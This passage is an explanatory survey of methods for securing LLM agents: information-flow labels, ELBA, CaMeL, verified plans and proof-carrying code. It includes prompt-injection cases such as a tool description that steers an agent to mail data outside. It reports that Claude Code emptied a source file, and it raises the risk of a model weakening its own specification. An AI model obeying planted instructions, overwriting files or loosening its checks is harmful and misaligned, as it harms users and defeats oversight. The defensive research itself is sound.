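*The output does not depend on the secret.* Suppose two programs each read a secret bit. One ignores it and sends 1, and the other sends the bit itself. If the bit is 1, both produce the same trace, "read the secret, send 1", even though only the second program leaks the secret. To tell them apart, we would need to know what each would have sent if the bit had been 0.

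Non-interference requires that a program's possible outputs do not depend on its secrets, and judging it requires comparing at least two runs. Clarkson and Schneider call such policies hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of allowed traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed *sets* of traces, so it can relate one run of a program to another. They also show that removing runs can make a program violate the policy. For example, a program that randomly outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit meets the policy, because both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is. If the runs that output 0 or 1 regardless of the secret are removed, the remaining program always outputs the secret.

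For some versions of non-interference, two finite traces are enough to prove a violation if they start with the same public data but produce different public outputs. A verifier can combine two copies of the program, give them the same public data and different secrets, and try to prove that their public outputs never differ. This is an ordinary safety property of the combined program. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same method works with k copies whenever k traces are enough to show a violation. The proof must be completed before the program runs, and for a general-purpose language, no method can find a proof for every program that satisfies the policy.

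A monitor can enforce a stricter policy that implies non-interference. The policy "no sending after reading the secret" roughly does this, provided that halting the program reveals nothing, but it also stops the harmless program that reads the secret and then always sends 1. A rewriter can instead supply a fixed dummy value whenever the program tries to read the secret, as with the hidden file. This enforces non-interference exactly if all output is public, but it doesn't suit an agent that also needs the real secret for a private report.

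### What ELBA settles before the run

ELBA combines a check before the run with checks during it. The operator's program calls a function named `agent`, which asks a model for a Haskell program of a required type, type-checks the answer and runs it. The generated program can call `agent` again to create a subagent, which lets the model react to what it has read. Zhou and colleagues used ELBA for three policies, and the share of the work done by the type-checker varies between them:

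| Study | Settled by the type-checker | Tested at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance: bibliography entries come only from DBLP | the program writes only entries that the library fetched | nothing further about provenance |
| File access: only authorised directories | the program uses only approved file operations, on paths it was given or derived | whether a derived path stays inside the directory |
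| Information flow: labels limit where data may go | the program acts only through the labelled library | every comparison of labels |

In the provenance study, the library returns each entry fetched from DBLP in a wrapper of type `Trusted`, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only `Trusted` values. As in the Safe Haskell plug-in example, the library hides the wrapper's constructor. Types can express this whole policy because it depends on which function produced a value, not on the value itself.

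Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 topics with the model Sonnet 5. ELBA's bibliographies contained 925 citations, none with a wrong author, year or DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). An ordinary agent with web search produced 1,002 citations, of which 19 had such an error. The agent also used 65 times as many input tokens as ELBA, because the model had to read search results that ELBA processed in code. The types do not guarantee that a cited paper is relevant to the topic.

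File access needs one test at run time, because an agent may build a path from text it reads during the task. The `Path` type stops a program from inventing a path, and the library tests each path the program derives. A program also cannot start again with a larger directory, because the function that sets the directory produces an ordinary `IO` action, which the program cannot run.

In the information-flow study, the type-checker only checks that the program uses the right library. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that fetches a web page and writes it to a channel reserved for data that the user controls. The program has the required type, so ELBA runs it, and the library raises an error when the program tries to write to the channel.

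If a program fails to type-check, no tool has run yet, so ELBA asks the model for another program. Agent calls needed 0.1 retries on average, and 0.26% of runs failed because the model repeatedly wrote programs with type errors. ELBA does not retry after a run-time error, because the program may already have sent messages or changed files.

### A label that rises with what the program has read

ELBA's third study uses the LIO library, which Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012) describe in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*. LIO labels every source and destination of data. The simplest case has two labels, Public and Secret. The notation L₁ ⊑ L₂ means that data labelled L₁ may flow to a place labelled L₂, so Public ⊑ Secret is true and Secret ⊑ Public is false. The join L₁ ⊔ L₂ is the least restrictive label to which data with either label may flow, so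 Public ⊔ Secret is Secret.

LIO also keeps a *current label* for the running program, and applies two rules:

- When the program reads data labelled L, its current label C becomes C ⊔ L.
- When the program writes to a place labelled L, LIO first tests whether C ⊑ L, and raises an error if not.

Suppose a program starts with the current label Public. It reads a price list labelled Public, and the current label stays the same. It writes to a public log, which LIO allows because Public ⊑ Public. It then reads the payroll, labelled Secret, and the current label rises to Secret. The program can still write to a secret file, but if it tries to write to the public log again, LIO raises an error because Secret ⊑ Public is false.

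With two labels, these rules amount to the two-state monitor above. They also prevent a less obvious leak, in which a program tests the secret and writes "yes" or "no" to the log. The text is not itself secret data, but the current label is already Secret when the program tries to write it, so the rules block the write.

The method is conservative because the current label covers everything the program holds. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, point out that after reading a secret, a program cannot even write the number 42 to a public place. LIO offers a partial remedy called `toLabeled`, which runs part of a program separately, so that the label rises only within that part, and seals the result in a labelled wrapper. The rest of the program can store or pass on the wrapper, and its label rises only if it opens the wrapper.

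LIO does not normally let a program change the label of a stored variable. Buiras and colleagues show that if labels could change freely, a program could change a label depending on a secret, then learn the secret by checking which labels had changed. They extend LIO with a controlled way to raise a label.

Exceptions can leak information in LIO, as they can in TACIT, so LIO gives each exception the current label. Code that catches the exception takes on that label before it continues.

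The one remaining leak is through whether a program finishes. A program can read a secret and then run for ever if the secret has a certain value, so anyone who notices whether it finishes learns something about the secret. LIO's proof of non-interference does not cover this, but LIO reduces the risk with a *clearance*, an upper limit on the current label. In an example by Stefan and colleagues, a member of a conference committee has a conflict of interest with one paper. If the program running on her behalf has a low enough clearance, LIO prevents it from reading that paper's reviews, so it cannot leak them.

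ELBA's labels record who may see the data and who has influenced it. Restrictions on influence work in the opposite direction to those on secrecy, because they must stop untrusted data from affecting trusted actions. When a program reads a web page, its current label then includes the website as an influence, and LIO refuses any action that requires data from the user alone. If the program gives the page to a subagent, the subagent runs under the same label. Whatever program the subagent's model writes, and whoever controls that model, the program has no more power than the policy gives the website.

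An operator can contain the effect by running the subagent inside `toLabeled`. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a subagent reads untrusted text and drafts a message. The outer agent receives the draft in a wrapper and passes it unopened to a function that sends messages, which applies the policy to the recipient and the text.

### CaMeL's separation of plan and data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks data at run time too, but it also limits what the planning model can read. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent between two models, so that the model that can use tools never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text instead.

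In CaMeL, the first model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python, which an interpreter runs. When the plan needs a fact from an email or a web page, the interpreter calls the second model, which returns the fact in a fixed format. The interpreter then stores it in a variable. An injection in the email can change that value, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

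In a small example from *CaMeLoT*, the plan reads the messages in a channel, uses the second model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends the text "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker who can post in the channel may be able to change the address, but not the text or the number of emails sent.

To deal with altered values, CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would deny the message to Bob even if nobody had attacked the channel and the address was correct.

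*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) models this arrangement in a small programming language and proves a form of non-interference, meaning that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value the system treats as trusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states explicitly that the plan is protected only if the second model does not control any part of the order of steps. If a plan makes a payment depend on that model's answer, an attacker can influence the decision.

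Because CaMeL has the full plan before any tool runs, a static check can enforce some of its policies. Nikolaou and colleagues could reproduce 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL used for AgentDojo. The other six depended on facts that exist only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file at that moment.

### Comparing the two systems

CaMeL and ELBA differ mainly in when the model has to decide what to do. CaMeL's planner commits to a plan before seeing any data, while ELBA's agents can read a result, create a subagent and choose the next step. CaMeL therefore protects the order of steps by keeping data away from the planner, and ELBA does so by limiting what the program may do after reading the data.

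Zhou and colleagues ran ELBA and CaMeL on the Slack part of AgentDojo with four models. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. In the tests with known injections, ELBA completed 40 to 52 of 105 tasks and CaMeL completed 22 to 30. Neither system let any of these injections succeed. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because its agents call the model more often.

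The two systems enforced different policies, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of ELBA's design. ELBA's policies came from a rule that Zhou and colleagues devised for this purpose, under which a program that reads untrusted data keeps only the privileges that the data's source has. The gap was much smaller with policies off, when ELBA completed 14 to 18 of the 21 tasks without an attack and CaMeL completed 13 to 17. GPT 5.4 did about equally well in both systems.

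*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose fewer tasks as models get better at planning. In these results, most of the loss appeared only when the policies were switched on, which suggests that planning is now the smaller problem.

### The worst-case test and its cost

The known injections could not show whether the policies worked, because the models resisted them anyway. In the worst-case test, whenever a subagent received data that contained an injection, ELBA removed the subagent's real task and gave it only the attacker's text. They ran the 105 pairings of task and attack seven times for each model, 735 runs in all:

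| Model | Injections resisted, policies on | Injections resisted, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

The perfect scores depend on one correction. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted 29 of the 2,940 runs as successful attacks because the agent opened a certain web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 and found no violation, since their policies allow an agent to open a fixed address before it has read anything sensitive. This is a fair reading of the policies, but an operator who wanted to prevent any visit to an attacker's site would need a stricter policy.

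Like TACIT's trials, these runs show that the software enforced the policy in practice, here against five different attacks. For untested attacks, the guarantee depends on the proofs about LIO and on the code that connects LIO to the tools.

The policies reduced the number of tasks each model completed by between 33% and 44%. Almost all of this reduction occurs even without an attack. With the policies on, Opus 4.7 completed 48% of tasks both in the worst case and when nobody attacked it. For the other three models, the two rates differ by less than two percentage points.

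Much of the loss is hard to avoid with this kind of rule, because users often want an agent to read something another person wrote and act on it, and that is the sequence the rule is meant to restrict. Labels record who influenced an action but not whether the user wanted that influence. A colleague's request and an attacker's instruction may reach the agent through the same channel and carry the same label.

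Losing a third of the tasks to these policies may be acceptable if a wrong action, such as a payment, would be hard or impossible to reverse. The agent can also ask the user to approve a step that fails a label test, so that the user loses some time instead of the whole task. The same policies are probably too strict for an agent whose mistakes are easy to correct, especially while its model resists the known attacks without them.

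### Limits that the language does not set

ELBA limits how deeply subagents can create further subagents, but its types, like Safe Haskell's, do not limit time or memory. Zhou and colleagues suggest that more elaborate type systems could set such limits in future, but for now something outside the language has to set them.

Time is the most awkward of these resources to limit. An operating system can kill a program after a fixed number of seconds, but how much the program gets done in that time depends on how busy the machine is. A limit that suits an idle machine may stop a program that is working correctly on a busy one, possibly while it is writing a file.

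WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, allows a more predictable limit. Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, can stop each run after a set number of instructions. The same program with the same inputs then stops at the same instruction on any machine. In Schneider's theory, counting steps instead of seconds makes a time limit enforceable. Stopping the program does not undo changes it has already made to files. The operator also still needs an ordinary time limit, because the instruction count does not advance while the program waits for a reply from the network.

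An operating system can also cap the memory and number of processes an agent uses, and can apply these caps to every program the agent starts, including those no type-checker has examined. WebAssembly code can call only the functions its host supplies, so an operator can prevent it from starting other programs by not supplying a function that does this.

As in the debate over Safe Haskell, outer limits guard against compiler bugs but cannot replace the checks inside the language, partly because they rely on less information. Hamlen and colleagues note that a mechanism, however powerful, fails if it cannot observe the events that matter to the policy. An operating system can detect that a program is writing to the bibliography file, but not whether the entry came from DBLP or the model made it up.

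The two layers are easy to combine for safety properties. Schneider shows that several monitors watching the same program enforce all of their policies, because each one only removes runs. Information flow is an exception. If a secret determines how long a program runs, an outer time limit can reveal part of the secret to anyone who learns whether the program was stopped. LIO's labels do not prevent this leak, so an operator worried about it should use a clearance to keep the program from reading the secret.

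## Policies that depend on what an action means

An agent can obey every label, limit and file permission and still do something its user would not have agreed to. A policy P might permit payments to a certain account, but whether a payment is acceptable depends on other facts, such as how much the user owes. Let A be the set of runs that the user would accept. Permitted but harmful actions occur in runs that satisfy P but fall outside A. Even a sound checker cannot show that no such runs exist, because nobody has written A down.

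This gap was known long before AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes two ways a program can harm its user even if access control works perfectly: it may not do what its author promised, or it may leak the user's data. Lampson knew of no general technical solution to broken promises "short of program certification". Wrong output at least gives the user evidence for a complaint, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

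### Three harmful actions that the rules permit

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for £450 and pays £540 instead. The supplier is an approved payee, so the payment is permitted. An ordinary type cannot catch the error, because both amounts are numbers. Refinement types, the more precise types that Zhao and colleagues hope to use, could set a limit of £500, which would stop this payment but not a mistaken one of £405. A refinement type can also relate a result to an input, so it could require the payment to equal the invoice total. A run-time test could make the same comparison just before payment.

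A written specification can cover the steps that led to the payment. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, use one for an airline's refunds. Slightly simplified, it reads:

> For every call c to the refund tool, there is a call c′ to the reservation lookup such that both concern the same reservation and c′.result ⇝ c.amount.

The arrow means that the amount depends on data the lookup returned. An agent that invents an amount breaks this rule, but one that refunds twice the fare obeys it, because the doubled figure also depends on the lookup. A stricter rule would state how to calculate the refund, and its author would have to know the airline's terms. In the invoice example, someone also has to know whether the total is right. If the supplier delivered only half the goods, £450 is the wrong amount even though it matches the invoice.

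In another case, an agent is allowed to delete any draft in a folder, and the user wants it to delete the outdated one. The operator could give the agent a capability for that file alone, but someone would first have to identify the outdated draft, which was the agent's job. A specification could require the agent to delete the file with the older modification date, but this fails if a colleague opened the outdated draft yesterday and saved it again. A run-time test could show the user the file's name and ask for confirmation, which helps if the user recognises the name.

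While the computer scientist Erik Meijer was preparing a talk, Claude Code ran a Perl command that emptied a source file, according to AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a written version of the talk. The command overwrote the file instead of deleting it, so a rule against deletion would not have applied.

Messages are the hardest case, because the harm comes from what the recipient does. An agent allowed to write to colleagues could tell the accounts department that an invoice is approved when it isn't. The message contains no secret and goes to a permitted address. A type could limit the agent to a few fixed messages, such as "the report is ready", which is safe but rules out most useful correspondence. A specification would have to formally define a message that misleads nobody, and its author would have to know what each recipient already believes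 and is likely to do.

Operators sometimes ask a second language model to judge such cases. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) classes this as verification, though it uses no formal prover. He and colleagues tested a guardrail in which a model judges each action. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the judge made no difference to the number of violations of the airline's rules, which was 11 with or without it. On longer tasks with files and documents, the judge reduced violations from 34 to 23. Predicting how a colleague will react to a message is probably harder than applying an airline's written rules.

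If the recipient is another agent, the operator can restrict how that agent acts on messages. For example, the agent might be allowed to pay an invoice only if the approval is in the accounting system, regardless of what an email contains. A person who receives the message needs a similar rule, but no checker can enforce it.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a host computer can safely run a program from an untrusted author, when the required safety properties can be defined. The host publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each. The policy also states what will be true when the host calls the program and what must be true when the program returns. The author sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host checks the proof once and can then run the program repeatedly without further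 checks.

The host must check that the proof applies to the program it received. To do this, it computes a verification condition, which is a logical formula built from the program, its pre- and postconditions and its loop invariants (statements that stay true on each pass through a loop). If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. The program's author computes the formula in the same way and proves it, and the host checks that this proof matches the formula it computed itself. If someone alters the program or the proof on the way, the check usually fails, and if it succeeds, the program the host received still obeys the policy.

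The host has to trust its own checking software and the soundness of its policy, but it doesn't have to trust the code's author, so the approach suits code written by a language model.

Necula's main example, a hand-written assembly function that adds up the numbers in a list, also shows how little a proof may establish. The policy requires the function to read only from permitted memory and to return an integer. The integer need not be the sum, so a function that always returned zero would also satisfy the policy.

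### Verifying a plan before it runs

*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) applies this idea to agents. The model writes a complete plan that names the tools to call and their order. A verifier checks the plan against a specification, and an interpreter runs it only if it passes. As in CaMeL, the model writes the plan before it reads any data, so text in an email cannot change the plan.

A hostile user or a dishonest tool description can still influence the plan. In one of Meijer's examples, the description of a tool for fetching emails includes an instruction to also send summaries to an outside address. The operator's specification does not allow data from the fetching tool to reach the body of an email sent outside the company. Existing program-analysis tools can search the plan for a data path that breaks this rule, and the verifier rejects the plan if they find one.

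Meijer also shows how a specification can go wrong. A tool called `delete_file` takes a pattern, so `*.txt` stands for all text files. Let F be the set of files before a call and F′ the set afterwards. With a precondition added to Meijer's example, the tool's contract might be:

- *Precondition*: at least one file in F matches the pattern.
- *Postcondition*: no file in F′ matches the pattern.

The user asks the agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The operator writes a postcondition that neither file exists after the plan runs. The model then writes a plan with the single call `delete_file("*.txt")`. The plan satisfies the postcondition but also deletes every other text file.

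The specification needs a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. Meijer adds one to the tool's contract: files that do not match the pattern are unaffected. He writes that the `*.txt` plan then fails to verify, but this also requires a frame condition for the plan itself, stating that all files except `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` are unaffected. With both conditions in place, the verifier can check a plan that deletes the two files separately. Let F₀ be the set of files at the start:

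1. `foo.txt` is in F₀, so the precondition of `delete_file("foo.txt")` holds. The call leaves F₁, which is F₀ without `foo.txt`.
2. `bar.txt` is still in F₁, because the tool's frame condition protects it. The precondition of `delete_file("bar.txt")` therefore holds, and the call leaves F₂, which is F₀ without either file.
3. F₂ lacks both files and still contains all the others, as the plan's specification requires.

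The plan with `*.txt` now fails because F₀ might contain `notes.txt`, which the plan would delete even though its frame condition protects that file. The verifier does not look in the folder, so it rejects this plan even if the folder contains no other text files.

In these examples, the verifier has to find the proof. In the later talk, the model supplies one with its plan, as in proof-carrying code. The written version gives a small example in Lean, in which a plan can read a file, remove a file or finish with an answer, and the policy forbids removal. A sample plan reads a source file and reports its length, and its proof has to hold for any text the file might contain. The guarantee covers only removal, and it assumes that the interpreter does only what each step describes. If the designer added an operation for writing files and the policy permitted it, a plan could empty a file, as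 Claude Code did, and still come with a valid proof.

### How verified plans and programs have performed

*Soteria* combines verified plans with checks during the run. For each airline or shop, a language model translates the written policy into formulas, and people correct them. Another model writes a plan. Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, checks that every tool call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. An agent then carries out the task using the plan as a guide, while a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule.

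He and colleagues tested this on 207 tasks with four models and found no violations of the formal rules. This is expected, since the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. The completion rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, *Soteria* completed 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the shop tasks, while the best competing method completed 56.0% and 46.5% without a violation. On the longer tasks with files and documents, *Soteria* completed 18.6%. An agent with no safeguards completed 30.2% of those, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule.

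The researchers also added the parts of the system one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Version | Violations with GPT-5.4-mini | Violations with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 |
| With plan verification | 10 | 24 |
| With reusable sub-plans | 12 | 22 |
| With the run-time monitor | 0 | 0 |

Verification alone prevented few violations. Some plans failed to verify within the permitted number of attempts, and the agent could depart from a plan that had passed, in ways the proof did not cover. Meijer's design prevents such departures because an interpreter runs exactly the plan that the verifier checked. *Soteria* has a strict mode that permits only the plan's own steps, for tasks where any departure would be unacceptable.

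In *MAGS*, Wu, Roberts and colleagues (2026) verify whole programs. Their agents translate a program into Dafny, repair it until it satisfies a fixed set of safety specifications, and convert it back into ordinary code. All 220 test programs passed verification: 100 for graphics processors, 100 short terminal programs and 20 for controlling a robot arm. When the researchers then ran independent tests, the graphics programs passed every safety test and kept their function, but 18 of the terminal programs failed the security tests despite their proofs.

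At first, the repaired robot programs were safe, but none of the 20 did its job as well as before, because the repairing agents often removed movements whose safety was hard to prove. For example, an arm that doesn't move objects satisfies a ban on collisions. When the agents had to work towards a simple definition of success for each task, 11 of the 20 programs kept their function, and all 20 still passed the safety tests.

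The proof can also cover the software that runs the agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves theorems about its interpreter and checks them in Lean, so every agent written in that language has the same information-flow guarantee. Prompt injections succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, and the system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policies switched off.

### The dispute over specifications

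Odersky and colleagues accept that full formal specifications could in principle make an agent's behaviour verifiable, but argue that precise specifications are "often unavailable or impractical". They describe types as "a lightweight middle ground". In TACIT, the safety rule is part of a function's type, so nobody has to write a separate specification.

Supporters of formal proof can answer that a type is also a specification, so it guarantees only what someone chose to specify. TACIT's protection, for example, depends on which directories the operator marks as classified. Types are also too coarse for many important rules. A type that separates secret from public text will not stop an agent from refunding the wrong fare.

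Wu and colleagues also argue that AI is removing the main obstacle to verification, the labour of writing proofs. They cite the seL4 operating-system kernel, whose verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Their own agents took between 36 and 68 minutes on average and cost about $9 to $10 per program. These results show that an operator can now afford a proof for a single important script, but they do not measure how much cheaper proof has become, because the programs are far smaller than a kernel and the properties are simpler.

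Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, predicted that AI could soon make up for the shortage of verification specialists. Later work supports this for writing proofs. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code develops specifications, loop invariants and proofs for published algorithms. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) lets coding agents write proofs for Coq, another proof checker, and bans the commands that would let them leave a step unproved. Coq checks each proof, so the user does not have to trust the agent. For some rules, nobody has to write a proof. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, proposes that businesses state their rules as simple if-then formulas, so that automatic solvers can check each plan.

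Making proofs easier to produce does not settle the dispute, because a proof does not show that the specification is right. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a program can pass verification against a specification too weak to capture what its author intended. A model can also draft the specification, but somebody has to compare the draft with what people want. He and colleagues checked theirs against the airline's policy clause by clause, and still had to correct some rules and add others when they audited the results. If the model that writes the program could also change the specification, it could make its task easier by weakening the rules. Wu and colleagues prevent this by freezing the specifications before the repairing agents start.

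A proof about the policy itself can expose some mistakes, such as a detailed rule that fails to serve a simpler aim, though people still have to choose the aims. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine and proves in Lean that one of its policies preserves seven safety properties over runs of any length. One such property might be that secret data never reaches the agent.

Both approaches have good evidence, but for different kinds of work. He and colleagues wrote the airline's 24 formulas in a few hours, and the same formulas then applied to every task. That effort is reasonable for refunds, which follow written rules and involve money. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder will not write a specification first, and may not know exactly what they want until they see the result. Here, types and narrow capabilities can limit the damage. The two approaches may also converge in refinement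 types, whose conditions are small specifications that a verifier could check.

### Effects that the formal model leaves out

A proof about a program applies to a mathematical model of that program, which may be incomplete. Among the 18 terminal programs that failed their security tests, the failures mostly involved privileged access and concurrency, whose effects the specifications did not fully describe. *PerMIT* (2026), which proves properties of a system for protecting an agent's long-term memory, acknowledges the same limitation, since Lean certifies the stated theorems but not that the model matches the system people run.

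Some effects are missing from almost every model. Lampson's confinement problem is to stop a program from passing its user's data to anyone else. Lampson sorts the routes into three kinds. *Storage channels* are files and other stored data that an outsider can read later. *Legitimate channels*, such as the bill for using the program, have a proper purpose but can carry extra information. *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can vary how busy a shared computer is in a pattern that another program observes.

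Time is a covert channel that affects agents too. Suppose a program reads a secret bit and then prints "done". It takes one second if the bit is 0 and five seconds if the bit is 1. A model that records only outputs gives both runs the same trace:

print "done".

The output does not depend on the secret, so the program satisfies non-interference, and the proof is correct. But anyone who times the program can learn the bit. No theorem about these traces can rule out the leak, because the traces do not record time. If the designer adds the time of each event to the model, the two traces differ and the program no longer satisfies non-interference. TACIT treats timing channels as out of scope for the same reason, since the type of `map` does not limit how long a function takes.

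As with LIO, whether a program finishes can reveal a secret. Necula's theorem guarantees that the postcondition holds *if* the program terminates, so a program that runs for ever satisfies every postcondition. A stronger specification that also requires termination can close this channel. In Dafny, a programmer can prove that a loop ends by naming a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot decrease for ever. If a program finishes whatever the secret is, finishing reveals nothing about the secret, but the running time still might.

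Lampson proposed *masking*, in which the user, not the program, determines what an outsider can observe through such channels. For an agent, the host could release every reply exactly one minute after the request. It would also have to make a program that missed the deadline look the same to outsiders as one that finished. Even the shortest task would then take a full minute. To hide the load on a shared machine, the operating system might have to slow programs down or create unnecessary disk activity.

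The easier option is to accept a small leak and limit its size. If an observer can distinguish k different durations, one run reveals at most log₂ k bits through its timing, which is 1 bit for two durations and 10 bits for 1,024. Rounding response times up to the next minute reduces k, and limiting the number of runs reduces the total. These limits cover only the channels the operator has thought of, and Lampson doubted there was any rigorous way to find every channel, even in a moderately complex system.
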